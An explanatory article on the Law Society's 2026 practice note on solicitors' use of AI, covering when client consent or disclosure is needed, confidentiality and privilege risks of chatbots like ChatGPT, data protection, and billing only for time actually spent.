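# The Law Society's 2026 guidance on client consent and billing when solicitors use AI

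## What the Law Society published and what force it has

On 21 October 2026 the Law Society of England and Wales published "Using artificial intelligence in legal practice", a practice note for solicitors. A practice note sets out the Law Society's view of good practice in one area. Under this one, a firm may sometimes need a client's consent to use AI, mainly when the use could breach the client's confidentiality. For many other uses it is enough to be open with the client, and internal administration may not require even that. The billing rule covers only time-based fees. A firm may bill only the time its people actually and properly spent, and should not bill the time a task would have taken without AI.

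The two rules take up a small part of a long document. Rose (2026), in *Law Society: You may sometimes need client consent to use AI*, a report for the trade news site Legal Futures, says the document's central point is that solicitors are accountable for work that AI produces. Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* has the same emphasis. The Law Society advises firms to match human involvement to the risk of each use, and to oversee systems more carefully as they become more autonomous. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated output, and suggests reading AI output as sceptically as a trainee's draft. It says solicitors may want to encourage clients to disclose their own use of AI, and that firms charging separately for AI should explain the charge and agree it with the client in advance. It knows of no positive duty on solicitors to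 use AI, and it asks them to consider the technology's environmental impact.

### What counts as AI

The glossary in the Law Society's introductory guide, *Generative AI – the essentials*, reflects the practice note. It uses "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term for computer systems that can perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech or analysing information. Generative AI is the branch that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to an input. It works from statistical patterns in its training data, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The Law Society notes that a generative AI system is not a search engine or a database.

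The glossary distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. An AI agent is a specialised program that carries out tasks with some autonomy, within a narrow scope set by a person. Agentic AI has more freedom. It plans and carries out multi-step tasks, may coordinate several agents, and its main output is action. On these definitions, a program that extracts renewal dates from a stack of leases is an agent, while a system that reads the leases, writes to the landlords and chases the replies is agentic AI. An April 2026 report cited in the guide found no evidence that anyone was using agentic AI in legal practice, but the Law Society covered it in the practice note six months later.

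The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which sets and enforces the conduct rules for solicitors and their firms, defines AI slightly differently. In its 2026 warning notice to the profession, *Misuse of AI*, the term means technology that has a degree of autonomy and can produce outputs that nobody explicitly determined or programmed in advance. An old document-assembly program that fills in a template from fixed rules might count as AI under the Law Society's wording but probably not under the SRA's. The difference seems to matter little at present, since the problems the notice describes come mainly from generative tools.

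### How many solicitors use it

The Law Society (2026) said in a press release of 24 March that most firms and solicitors now use AI for routine tasks such as drafting documents and analysing case materials. LexisNexis' *Small law firms turn to AI to increase efficiency* gives percentages from an earlier survey of more than 800 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland, conducted in September 2024. Among lawyers at small firms, 41% were using generative AI for work, up from 13% in July 2023, and another 41% planned to. The share with no plans to use it had dropped from 69% to 16%.

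These figures are now two years old and cover only small firms. LexisNexis also has an interest in the result because it sells a legal AI product. The figures are better evidence of how fast use was growing in 2023 and 2024 than of how many solicitors use AI today. If the Law Society is right about the majority, though, questions of consent and billing now arise in the ordinary work of most firms.

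### Who advises and who disciplines

The Law Society once regulated solicitors as well as representing them, and it is still the profession's "approved regulator" under the Legal Services Act 2007. However, the Legal Services Board (2018), which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, describes the SRA as the arm to which the Law Society has delegated its regulatory functions. Lexis+'s *The Law Society of England and Wales definition* explains how the two bodies now divide the work. The Law Society represents and supports solicitors, issues practice guidance, provides training and argues for law reform. The SRA, which operates independently, sets the professional standards and keeps the roll, the official register of solicitors.

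So the Law Society cannot discipline anyone for ignoring its AI practice note. When the SRA investigates a solicitor, it applies its own rules and the general law. The sources of a solicitor's duties rank roughly as follows.

| Source | Who makes it | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute and case law | Parliament and the courts | Binding |
| SRA Principles and Codes of Conduct | The SRA, under powers from statute | Binding; a breach can lead to discipline |
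| SRA warning notice | The SRA | The SRA takes it into account; failing to have proper regard to it risks discipline |
| Law Society practice note | The Law Society | Not compulsory; a solicitor should be able to justify a departure |

The UK has no general AI act, and the Law Society reports no current plans for one. Solicitors who use AI therefore work under older, broader law, such as data protection law and their duties to the courts. The EU's AI Act may also apply to firms with clients in the EU.

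The SRA Principles are seven short duties, among them to act with honesty, with integrity and in the best interests of each client. The SRA's *Annex A the new rules* (2018) records that its board made them in May 2018 under section 31 of the Solicitors Act 1974. This statutory basis distinguishes them from guidance. The Codes of Conduct, one for individual solicitors and one for firms, are more specific. The two most relevant paragraphs are 6.3, which requires solicitors to keep a client's affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents, and 1.4, which forbids them to mislead clients. Neither mentions AI, and the SRA has no general AI-specific rule on what firms must disclose to clients.

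The SRA's warning notice of 17 August 2026 explains how its existing rules apply to two problems it had seen: false material in court and other documents, and confidential information in AI tools. Warning notices do not add new rules, but the SRA said it will have regard to this one when it exercises its regulatory functions.

The practice note's two rules therefore have unequal regulatory backing. Confidentiality is one of the two subjects of the SRA's notice, so a firm that ignores the Law Society's advice on consent may well be ignoring its regulator too. The notice does not cover billing, although a firm that charged for hours nobody worked would still have to answer under paragraph 1.4 for misleading its client.

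### What follows from departing from a practice note

The Law Society has long attached a standard statement of status to its practice notes. The wording is almost unchanged between *Solicitors offering legal services to the public from unregulated entities* (2019) and a note of October 2025 quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Law Society issues practice note on Mazur and the conduct of litigation*. Under this statement, a practice note represents the Law Society's view of good practice and is not the only standard that solicitors can follow. They need not follow it, though doing so "will make it easier to account to oversight bodies" for what they did. A practice note is not legal advice, and the Law Society accepts no legal liability for it. The AI note presumably has the same status.

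The Law Society says its practice notes "do not necessarily provide a defence" to complaints of misconduct or poor service. A firm could follow the AI note closely and still breach the SRA's rules, because the SRA decides what those rules require.

The 2019 note also defines three words on which much of the practical force depends:

- "Must" marks a specific requirement of legislation or of the SRA's mandatory rules. The solicitor has to comply unless an exemption or defence applies.
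- "Should", outside a regulatory context, marks what the Law Society regards as good practice in most situations. A solicitor who takes another route should be able to explain to oversight bodies why it suited the practice or the particular client.
- "May" introduces options. Even here the solicitor may have to justify the choice.

If the AI note uses "must" and "should" in the same way, the passages Rose quotes differ in strength. Firms "must" ensure that any use of identifiable client data is lawful and consistent with their regulatory obligations, which they would have to do even without the Law Society's guidance. They "should not" bill for the time that AI saved. Using client information in a way that could breach confidentiality "is likely to require specific client consent", which reads as a judgement about how an existing duty applies.

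Where the note says "should", a firm can depart from it for good reason, and for much of the note such reasons are easy to imagine. For example, a sole practitioner might reasonably organise human review differently from a firm of a thousand lawyers. A good reason for billing by the hour for time that nobody spent is much harder to imagine. The Code separately requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions and actions to show that they complied with the SRA's rules, so a firm that departs from the note would be wise to record its reasons at the time.

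### How the guidance developed

The Law Society's position on consent goes back at least to July 2021, when its *Lawtech and ethics principles report* set out five principles for "lawtech", its broad term for technology in legal work. The Legal Futures headline, "Law Society: Solicitors must not use AI without clients' consent", was much stricter than the 2026 advice. The Law Society now refers to the 2021 work as research. By September 2025 it also offered solicitors an introductory guide to generative AI, and on 24 March 2026 it launched a guide to buying technology, in which it stressed that human oversight is a continuing requirement.

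The SRA's warning notice followed on 17 August 2026 and listed both Law Society guides among further sources of information. This shows that the regulator considers the guides useful, but it does not make them rules. The practice note came two months later. It is the only one of these Law Society documents with that status, so solicitors will find departing from it the hardest to justify.

It is not entirely clear whether the Law Society has revised the note since. On 23 November 2026 its list of AI resources, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech*, still dated the note 21 October, but the dates on that list are a weak guide to what a page contains. The list also dated the generative AI guide 30 June 2026, yet on 26 November the guide discussed the SRA's notice from August and a report from October.

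The October report came from a working group of the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on the civil courts, and concerns the use of AI in preparing court documents. The Law Society guide refers readers to the practice note for more on the report. The report was in the news on 30 October, nine days after the note appeared, so either the original note already covered it or the Law Society added the passage later without changing the note's date.

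The Law Society has changed its guidance quickly before. *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* (2025), its practice note on who may run a court case, opened with a list of work generally open to staff without authorisation. The day after the note was issued, that list included signing a statement of truth, the formal declaration that a document's contents are true. The item was missing from the version that Local Government Lawyer quoted the following week. A firm that expects to rely on the AI note in a later dispute should therefore keep a dated copy of the version it followed.

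## What happens to client information inside an AI tool, and why that can require consent

Whether a solicitor needs a client's consent to use an AI tool depends mainly on who else can see, keep or reuse the client's information. Suppose a solicitor pastes a draft witness statement into ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, and asks for a shorter version. On every ChatGPT plan, the text travels to servers run by OpenAI or its suppliers, where a model processes it and returns an answer. What happens to the statement afterwards depends on the plan, the settings and the contract.

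### The path of a document

The table compares three ways of using OpenAI's models. The last column is for a firm that has built its own tool, which sends text to the model through OpenAI's API (a connection for other companies' software). The firm has an agreement that OpenAI will store nothing ("zero data retention").

| Step | Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | Business account (Business or Enterprise) | Firm's own tool with zero data retention |
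| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing | OpenAI's or its suppliers' servers | The same, under a contractual duty of confidence | The same, under a contractual duty of confidence |
| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat | Business: until the user deletes it. Enterprise: the firm sets the period | None at OpenAI |
| Review by people | Possible, including to improve models unless the user opts out | Possible for limited purposes | No stored text to review |
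| Training | On by default | Off by default | Off by default |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the user's request, with exceptions | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Nothing to delete |

A firm can also run a model on its own computers. The document then never reaches an outside provider, and the firm decides who may read it and how long to keep it.

OpenAI stores content from personal accounts in the US and around the world. It may send parts of this content to contractors for safety work or to label the text. Authorised staff and contractors may read these chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help users who ask for support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want "reviewed or used".

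According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing for training is on for paying Plus and Pro subscribers, as it is for free users, until they switch off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Opting out affects only new conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a user who has opted out later rates an answer, even with one click on the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including any witness statement in it.

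Deleting a chat also does not always erase its contents immediately or completely. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already "de-identified" it and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. A file saved separately in the account's library remains after the chat is deleted. Even a "temporary" chat, which OpenAI does not use for training, may stay on its systems for 30 days.

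The legal exception mattered in 2025, when a US court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep users' content indefinitely, including chats they had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected plans as Free, Plus, Pro, Team (the small-business plan since renamed Business) and the ordinary API. Enterprise accounts and zero-retention customers were exempt. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the UK. But while the order was in force, a small law firm on the Team plan could not have had a client's document erased on request.

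Business customers get better terms, though these vary by plan. OpenAI's *Business Terms* treat customer content as confidential and let OpenAI use it only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the agreement. OpenAI (2026) lists control over data retention for Enterprise customers but not for the Business plan. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, eligible Enterprise and API customers can store content in the UK, but regional processing is available only in the US and Europe. A document stored in the UK may therefore still go abroad each time the model processes it.

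Sharing inside the firm also matters, especially where separate teams act for competing clients. On the ChatGPT Business plan, colleagues cannot automatically see each other's chats, and outsiders cannot open shared links. But OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* explains that only Enterprise customers can turn shared links off altogether.

Other providers' terms have a similar structure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the customer has agreed otherwise or uses a service with longer storage. Anthropic also keeps data longer when it needs it to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Its workplace products keep chats until the user deletes them.

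### When paragraph 6.3 requires consent

Paragraph 6.3, the confidentiality rule, is the same in both SRA Codes. It requires a solicitor to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the client consents to disclosure or the law requires or permits it. "Affairs" is a broad term that covers both a company's plan to buy a competitor and a person's divorce.

If the firm runs the model on its own computers, no outsider receives the information, so there is no outside disclosure for the client to consent to. When a solicitor puts a witness statement into a personal ChatGPT account, an outside company receives it, with permission to read it for several purposes and, by default, to train on it. No law requires the solicitor to send it there, and it is hard to think of one that would permit it, so the solicitor would need the client's consent.

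Business accounts are harder to classify. The document does leave the firm, but so do the emails and files that many firms store with cloud companies, usually without asking each client's permission. The barrister Peter Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that processing under a binding duty of confidence is not disclosure. If he is right, a good contract with the provider removes the need for specific consent under paragraph 6.3. The SRA's warning notice is consistent with this view, because it allows firms to put client information into AI systems that have suitable safeguards and contains no instruction to ask the client each time.

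Fields suggests that solicitors and barristers ask whether the provider reserves the right to let a human see the data. Taken literally, this test is too strict. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks technology companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's rules for business data sent through the API. These allow authorised employees to access stored data for engineering support, to investigate possible abuse and for legal compliance, and specialised contractors may have access too. Many ordinary business accounts would fail the test under such terms, and so might a firm's own outsourced IT support. It seems more useful to ask why someone may look at the data and whether they must keep it confidential.

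The SRA expects contractual, technical and organisational safeguards before anyone enters client information into an AI system. Firms should satisfy themselves that:

- the data stays within a secure environment;
- unauthorised third parties cannot access it;
- nobody uses it to train models, except where this is explicitly authorised and appropriate;
- nobody keeps it longer than necessary.

A ChatGPT Plus account on its default settings allows OpenAI to train on the user's chats. A ChatGPT Business account does not, but it leaves retention largely to individual users, so the firm would need to make sure staff delete old chats. The SRA warns that paid tools can be as unsuitable as free ones. It also tells in-house solicitors to take particular care with tools their employer has built, because these may not be designed for legal work.

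The notice does not specify who must authorise training, though presumably it is the client, since the information is the client's. It also does not waive the safeguards for clients who consent. Consent can prevent a breach of paragraph 6.3, but a firm that then used an insecure tool would still have to explain why using it was in the client's best interests.

The Law Society advises firms to review a vendor's data management and security regularly, and to find out whether a tool is a closed system or also trains models for third parties. Vendors can change their terms after a firm has checked them. ConductAtlas reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had changed its privacy policy four times in one week.

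### What the Upper Tribunal said about ChatGPT

The SRA's warning about confidentiality draws on the Upper Tribunal's decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* [2026] UKUT 81 (IAC). "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country, and many lawyers call the decision *Munir* after the other claimant. The tribunal's immigration chamber had called in two lawyers over citations of cases that did not exist, using its power to police the conduct of lawyers who appear before it.

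One case involved an immigration adviser who was also a solicitor. When the judges questioned him about the citation, he said he had used ChatGPT to improve his draft emails explaining Home Office decisions to clients, pasting in the emails, and had uploaded the decision letters to get summaries. He now realised this was a data breach, he told them, and said he would inform the clients and both his regulators. The other case was about a junior's drafting and a solicitor's failure to check it, and the judgment doesn't mention any uploading of client documents in that case.

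In paragraph 21, the tribunal called ChatGPT an "open source AI tool" and said that putting such letters into it places them "on the internet in the public domain", breaching confidentiality and waiving legal privilege, the client's right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer from courts and opponents. It said "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarise documents "without these risks". In its closing summary, the tribunal added that such uploads should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

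The tribunal did not need any of this to decide whether to refer the two lawyers to their regulators. It did not refer the adviser because he had already reported himself, but said it would otherwise have referred him over the false citation. It referred the other solicitor for false citations and poor supervision. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that nobody had asked the tribunal to find that any particular document had lost its privilege. Fields adds that no party argued the point and that the judges heard no evidence about how the technology works. Upper Tribunal decisions do not bind the High Court, though Osborne Clarke describes them as highly persuasive.

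The tribunal also used the wrong terms for the technology. Peter Lee of the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in the Law Gazette that anyone may inspect, modify and reuse the code of open-source software under a licence. ChatGPT is a proprietary service, as Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes, so in that sense it is as closed as Copilot. Lee suggests reading "open-source" as "public" or "consumer". A firm that took the tribunal literally might reject an open-source model running on its own computers, which is among the most private ways to use AI, and trust a consumer chatbot because its code is not public.

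Typing text into ChatGPT does not publish it, because a stranger cannot look up someone else's chat. Hogan Lovells' *AI, privilege and the courts* reports that Colin Passmore KC made this point at a panel in April 2026, comparing such text to hacked documents that are online but that ordinary people cannot readily find. The law firm considered the argument interesting but no basis for taking the risk.

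### Whether privilege is really lost

Even if the text is not in the public domain, it may no longer be confidential, and without confidentiality there is no privilege. Several commentators expect courts to follow the tribunal. Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* treats the loss of privilege as permanent, in line with established English law on waiver. Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* says it would be surprising if later cases took a different approach. Guidance for judges from October 2025, quoted in Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*, says that anything typed into a public chatbot "should be seen as being published to all the world". This is a sensible precaution for judges, but it does not decide a point of law.

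The better argument that privilege is lost rests on the provider's terms. In *United States v Heppner*, a New York federal court held in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with a consumer chatbot were not privileged. Fields explains that two of the court's three reasons depended on American rules about the lawyer-client relationship. The third carries over more easily to English law. The platform's privacy policy stated that the platform collected users' inputs and might disclose them to third parties. However, Bourton, Whittaker and Kolodziej describe another recent American ruling on public AI tools that reached the opposite outcome.

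An English court has reasons to be more cautious than the tribunal was. Under English law, a document can stay privileged against the rest of the world after its owner has shown it to someone in confidence. OpenAI restricts and logs staff access even to consumer chats, and it binds its contractors to confidentiality. Privilege also belongs to the client, and the tribunal did not discuss whether a lawyer's careless upload, made without the client's approval, should count as the client's waiver. Some of the documents in the case may not have been privileged anyway. A Home Office decision letter is the other side's document, whereas an email advising a client about it is much more clearly privileged.

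Some lawyers also make a weak argument against loss, that uploading discloses nothing because an AI model turns text into long lists of numbers no human can read. Fields answers that researchers at Cornell have recovered names, dates and financial details from such numbers. More simply, ChatGPT saves the conversation itself until the user deletes it.

In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court, allowed that there might be more to say about what happens to information in public systems, but said that "one cannot assume that confidentiality is preserved". The SRA is also less categorical than the tribunal, saying that privilege "may be" permanently waived. The tribunal was probably wrong about the public domain but may still be right about privilege, at least for accounts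 that allow training. A personal account with training switched off would be a closer case, and no English court has decided one.

The risk looks much smaller for secure systems. Birss found it hard to see how a lawyer's use of one could affect the client's privilege, since lawyers have always consulted textbooks and other sources. Judges now use a secure version of Copilot. But as Fields stresses, the protection is mostly contractual, because Copilot also processes documents on computers outside the firm. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the client could still lose privilege later if the information stopped being confidential.

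### Consent under data protection law

Data protection law uses "consent" in a different sense. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) protects living people whose personal data an organisation handles, whether or not they are its clients. The organisation needs a lawful basis to handle that data. The person's consent is one, and others include a contract with that person, a legal obligation, and "legitimate interests", a genuine need that the person's own interests do not override.

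For example, an employer defending a claim by a former employee can, as the client, agree under paragraph 6.3 to its solicitor disclosing its affairs. It cannot consent for the former employee, whose medical records may be in the file, or for the witnesses. The solicitor would not normally ask the former employee for consent either. The usual basis for using the data would be legitimate interests, together with a further condition that allows the use of health data where legal claims require it. When the client is an individual, the firm can often rely on its contract with the client to use that client's own data.

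Firms also avoid consent as a lawful basis because it has to be freely given, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A firm could hardly run a trial if a hostile witness could stop it from using their data.

A client's consent to an AI tool does not remove the firm's duties under data protection law. The firm still has to tell people how it uses their data and use only the data the task needs. If the provider handles personal data on the firm's behalf, the firm also needs a written contract with the provider that covers this. OpenAI supplies one to business customers, in force since 1 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). A UK firm makes this contract with the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC, rather than the Irish company that serves customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so the firm also has to consider the rules on sending personal data abroad. The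 contract supplements OpenAI's business agreement, which a solicitor with a personal account does not have.

Separate rules apply when software makes significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. The Law Society notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions more widely than before, but keeps safeguards such as human intervention and a way to challenge the decision. These rules would apply if a firm let AI reject job applicants by itself, but not if a solicitor used it to shorten a witness statement.

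### What anonymising a document achieves

A solicitor can avoid many of these problems by removing details that identify the client before uploading the text. If nobody can reasonably work out who the text is about, data protection law no longer applies to it, and the solicitor has not revealed a particular client's affairs. Many questions, such as how long a homeowner has to sue over a defective roof, need no client details.

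If a firm replaces a client's name with "Client A", the text is still personal data in the firm's hands, because the firm knows who Client A is. The remaining facts may also identify the client to others. Birss said that judges use AI to help anonymise their judgments, and that it picked out combinations of details that could allow "jigsaw identification" even though no single detail named anyone. For example, a reference to the dismissal of the only heart surgeon at a small hospital would identify the surgeon without a name. A provider may also know which firm holds the account, and published judgments often show which firms acted for whom.

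OpenAI need not delete chats that it has de-identified, even when the user asks. Here too, a firm has no practical way to check how thoroughly OpenAI has removed the details that identify a client.

The solicitor also has to anonymise the document before it reaches a public chatbot, because asking the chatbot to remove the names would disclose them. Some tasks need details that anonymising removes. A witness statement without dates, places or relationships, for example, is of little use for checking chronology, so for that task the firm needs either a secure system or the client's consent to the disclosure.

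## Which uses need consent, which need disclosure and how consent is obtained

The Law Society sorts uses of AI by what happens to the client's information and whether AI takes part in dealing with the client. Some uses need informed consent, which means the client agrees to a specific use after the firm explains its risks and alternatives. Others need only disclosure, which means the firm tells the client about the use without asking permission. The table gives the practice note's wording as Rose reports it.

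| Use of AI | What the firm probably has to do | The Law Society's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal administration | Nothing specific | Disclosure or consent "may not be required" |
| Work in the firm's own secure systems, where the data trains nothing | Tell the client | "Not likely, of itself, to require informed consent"; the right approach "is likely to be transparency" |
| Dealing with clients, or giving them information or advice | Tell the client where AI comes in | Solicitors should make sure clients understand where AI will play a part in their matter |
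| Use that could breach confidentiality, including training | Get consent | "Likely to require specific client consent" |

The categories overlap. If a solicitor drafts a letter of advice with a secure tool, the second and third rows both apply. Internal administration can also involve client data. For example, a program that chases unpaid invoices handles clients' names, debts and sometimes a description of the work, so the firm still has to comply with data protection law and its duty of confidentiality.

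The words "of itself" in the second row allow for exceptions. Using a secure tool does not create a need for consent, but something else might, such as a client's written instruction to keep its documents out of AI tools.

The SRA's general rules provide some basis for disclosure. Paragraph 8.6 of the Code for solicitors requires them to give clients information in a way they can understand, so that clients can make informed decisions about their options and how the firm will handle their matter. The Law Society's *Lawtech and Ethics Principles* (2021) applied this paragraph to legal technology. A sensible test is whether knowing about the AI could affect a choice the client has to make. Under that test, a firm would disclose a chatbot that answers questions in place of a solicitor, but not a spell-checker.

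### Five cases

A solicitor who uses AI to transcribe a client meeting should at least tell the client first. If the recording stays in a secure system that does not use it to train AI, the Law Society's wording suggests that telling the client is enough. But a transcript may differ from other documents because it captures remarks that a solicitor would leave out of an ordinary note, and a client who knows about the recording may speak less freely. Asking everyone present for consent before recording, including any interpreter or relative, takes a few seconds and avoids the problem. If the transcription app has consumer terms that let its maker reuse recordings, the solicitor needs specific consent and would do better to choose another app.

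Disclosure is again probably enough for medical records in a secure tool, such as when a personal injury solicitor wants a chronology of 900 pages of hospital notes. The SRA expects safeguards that suit the nature and sensitivity of the information, so the firm should check this tool more carefully than one it uses for leases. The Law Society's categories do not depend on sensitivity, however, and it is unclear whether an especially private record, such as a psychiatric admission, would separately justify asking for consent. A firm could reasonably ask, particularly if the admission has little to do with the injury.

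A firm needs a client's specific consent to paste their letter into a free chatbot, and should avoid doing so even with consent. In its introductory guide, the Law Society tells solicitors not to put any confidential data into a free online service if they have no other relationship with the provider. If a client asked for this, perhaps to save money, their consent would be clear, but the solicitor would still have to explain the risk to privilege and should offer a safer tool.

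Clients who use a firm's chatbot should know that its answers come from AI. A human name and photograph on the screen could breach the rule against misleading clients. Someone making a first enquiry has not yet received a client care letter, which sets out the service, terms and charges, so the firm has to show the AI notice on the screen before the person starts typing. In a 2025 slide presentation, Olivier Roth, a policy manager at the SRA, gave an immigration firm's intake chatbot with data controls as an example of good practice (Roth, in *Innovating with AI in your firm*). Paragraph 6.3, the confidentiality rule, mentions only current and former clients, so it is less certain how it applies to an enquirer who never becomes a client. Data protection law would still apply, and the general law of confidence probably would too.

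According to Legal Futures' *Clients demanding AI chatbots to "circumvent lawyers"*, large firms told the Law Society that clients increasingly ask for chatbots trained on their own matters, which they could question without going through a lawyer. A client that commissions such a tool has agreed to the use of its own information in it, but that agreement would not let the firm use the information in a chatbot for someone else.

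The hardest case is training a firm's own model on old files, which is likely to need specific consent. A client care letter from 2012 is unlikely to mention such training. A firm with 20,000 closed files could not realistically ask every former client, and some will have moved or died, or will be companies that no longer exist.

Such a firm might argue that it does not need consent. The Law Society's sentence is about use "that could breach confidentiality, including to train AI", which could mean that all training on client information carries that risk, or only some of it. If the model runs on the firm's own computers, no outsider learns anything during training, but the model could later reproduce a price or settlement figure from an old file when it answers a question for another client. Legal Futures reports that firms had raised the practical problems of putting client data into a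 generative tool that the whole practice could then use for other clients. They also feared that anonymising the data would be "a burden that negates the efficiency gains".

The cautious reading seems right for training. The Law Society's guide advises firms, as a general rule, to create fictional data for testing tools and building templates. A firm that mainly wants its lawyers to find and reuse old work may not need to train a model. It can use a search tool that looks up documents when a lawyer asks a question, and limit each lawyer to the files they may already open. That limit is much harder to impose on a model trained on all the files.

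### How far the advice has changed

The Law Society's advice has changed less since 2021 than the strict headline on Rose's report of its lawtech principles suggests. The Law Society said in the principles that they were neither a practice note nor mandatory. It presented informed consent as a principle of the American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organisation in the US, whose work it described as "useful supplementary context".

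The Law Society itself asked for less, advising firms to describe at the outset how they might automate parts of the work, find out how much risk the client would accept and outline the safeguards. If a client asked, the firm should be able to explain in plain English how it had used the technology. This is close to what the Law Society now calls transparency.

Readers could easily miss the distinction, because the ABA's advice appeared as something "solicitors should" do, and the principles defined "should" as best practice. Artificial Lawyer's *Law Society Loses The Plot Over AI and Ethics* (2021) noted that the idea seemed to come from the ABA, but criticised it as the Law Society's own position. It called the position absurd, arguing that the largest legal research platforms and Google's search engine already used machine learning, and that a firm that sought consent each time would be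 constantly on the phone. Artificial Lawyer expected large firms to ignore the advice and worried that it would put small and medium-sized firms off useful technology.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2026 advice, under which a lawyer who searches for cases in a secure system probably doesn't need consent. Artificial Lawyer also saw no ethical question in tools that amounted to "word search on steroids", with lawyers involved at every stage. That argument is weaker now because today's tools also write advice and talk to clients, which gives clients more reason to want to know about them.

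The SRA's slides were stricter than the Law Society's 2026 note. Under "core principles", Roth listed "No identifiable client data without informed consent", followed by a warning never to put raw client data into public tools. Taken literally, the first line would require consent before a firm summarised medical records, even in a secure system. The Law Society's note says consent is unlikely to be necessary in that case.

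However, the slides were not a rule. They described two sets of guidance, one of them on client data, as still "in development", and Roth invited feedback. The SRA's warning notice of August 2026 does not repeat the line about consent, and its list of further resources contains no guidance on client data. The SRA may have changed its mind or may still be working on the guidance. Until it publishes something more definite, a firm with a properly checked secure system has little reason to treat the slide as binding.

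The Law Society's advice is not entirely consistent. Its introductory guide advises solicitors and clients to decide together whether and how to use generative AI in the client's matter, which is closer to consent for every use than the practice note's position. The practice note is more detailed and has a higher status, so a firm can reasonably follow it where the two differ. A firm can also reasonably choose to discuss AI with every client.

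### What the client needs to know

Where a use does need consent, the client has to understand what they are agreeing to. The Law Society's guide lists questions that firms should be able to answer before they share client data with an AI company. With the SRA's concerns about training, retention and privilege added, they give a fairly complete outline of what to tell the client:

- which information the firm wants to use, and what for;
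- who will process and store it, in which country, and who can see it;
- whether anyone will train a model on it, and how long anyone will keep it;
- what could go wrong, including the possible loss of confidentiality and privilege;
- how else the firm could do the work, and what that would cost;
- how to refuse or withdraw.

Naming the product may not be enough. The Law Society warns that some tools run on another company's AI platform, and that details such as a file's name and author may reach that company too. A client who agrees to the use of a legal research product may not know that OpenAI or Anthropic supplies its model.

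The explanation can be short and still give the client a real choice. A firm that wanted to train a drafting tool on a client's lease could write: "We would like to use the lease we drafted for you to train a tool that only our staff can use. It runs on our own computers. There is a small risk that wording from your lease will appear in another client's document, and we may not be able to remove the lease from the tool later. If you say no, we will carry on with your matter in the same way and at the same price."

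### Whether a standard clause is enough

The Law Society says a client care letter or the terms of engagement "may be an appropriate place" to deal with consent. A firm could also use a separate form or an email. Paragraph 6.3 requires only that "the client consents" and prescribes no form, so a signed standard clause can count in principle, though in practice that depends on what the clause covers.

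A clause such as "we may use AI tools to help us deliver our services" is adequate disclosure for many uses in a secure system. Signing it does not give specific or informed consent, because the clause doesn't identify the information or the tool, or explain the risks. Consent is much more likely to count as specific and informed if the clause names the tool, the documents and the purpose, explains the risks and lets the client tick "yes" or "no", even if every client receives the same wording.

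Under Spurling Legal's AI policy, by contrast, a client's engagement with the firm "constitutes consent" to the AI use the policy describes. Anyone who disagrees can contact the firm to discuss alternatives or refrain from using its services. This is weak evidence of informed consent, since a client can engage a firm without reading its AI policy. The clause does little harm if the firm uses only secure tools, for which it probably needs no consent anyway. But if the firm relied on the clause to put a client's documents into a tool that trained on them, it would have trouble showing that the client had agreed.

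Consumer law also restricts such clauses. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term in a contract with a consumer does not bind the consumer, and written terms must be in plain and intelligible language. A sentence on page nine of a contract that let a firm train AI on a client's divorce papers would risk being found unfair, even if it were plainly worded.

A client who signed a care letter in 2024 cannot have given specific consent to a tool that the firm bought in 2026 and uses for a different purpose. In a long case, the firm would have to ask for consent again and probably update its disclosure.

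### What firms and their clients ask of each other

Several firms publish their AI terms, most of which describe disclosure more than consent. Geldards' client page, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, says that the law firm may use AI for tasks such as research and summarising documents, and that its lawyers remain responsible for all advice. The page answers "No" to the question of whether client data will train AI systems, then explains that Geldards does not let confidential client information train public or third-party systems "without appropriate safeguards and contractual protections". This explanation is narrower than the "No", because it leaves room for a third party to train on client information under a suitable contract and does not cover models that the firm might train itself. The page discloses everyday use, but it could not serve as consent to training, because a client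 who read only the "No" would think there was none.

Burges Salmon is more definite, saying that it does not put client information into generative AI tools that are open source or that the developer uses for training. It also undertakes to discuss certain uses with the client. *Use Of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, from the London firm Hodge Jones & Allen, rules out the consumer versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A client can understand a list of named tools more easily than a general promise of security.

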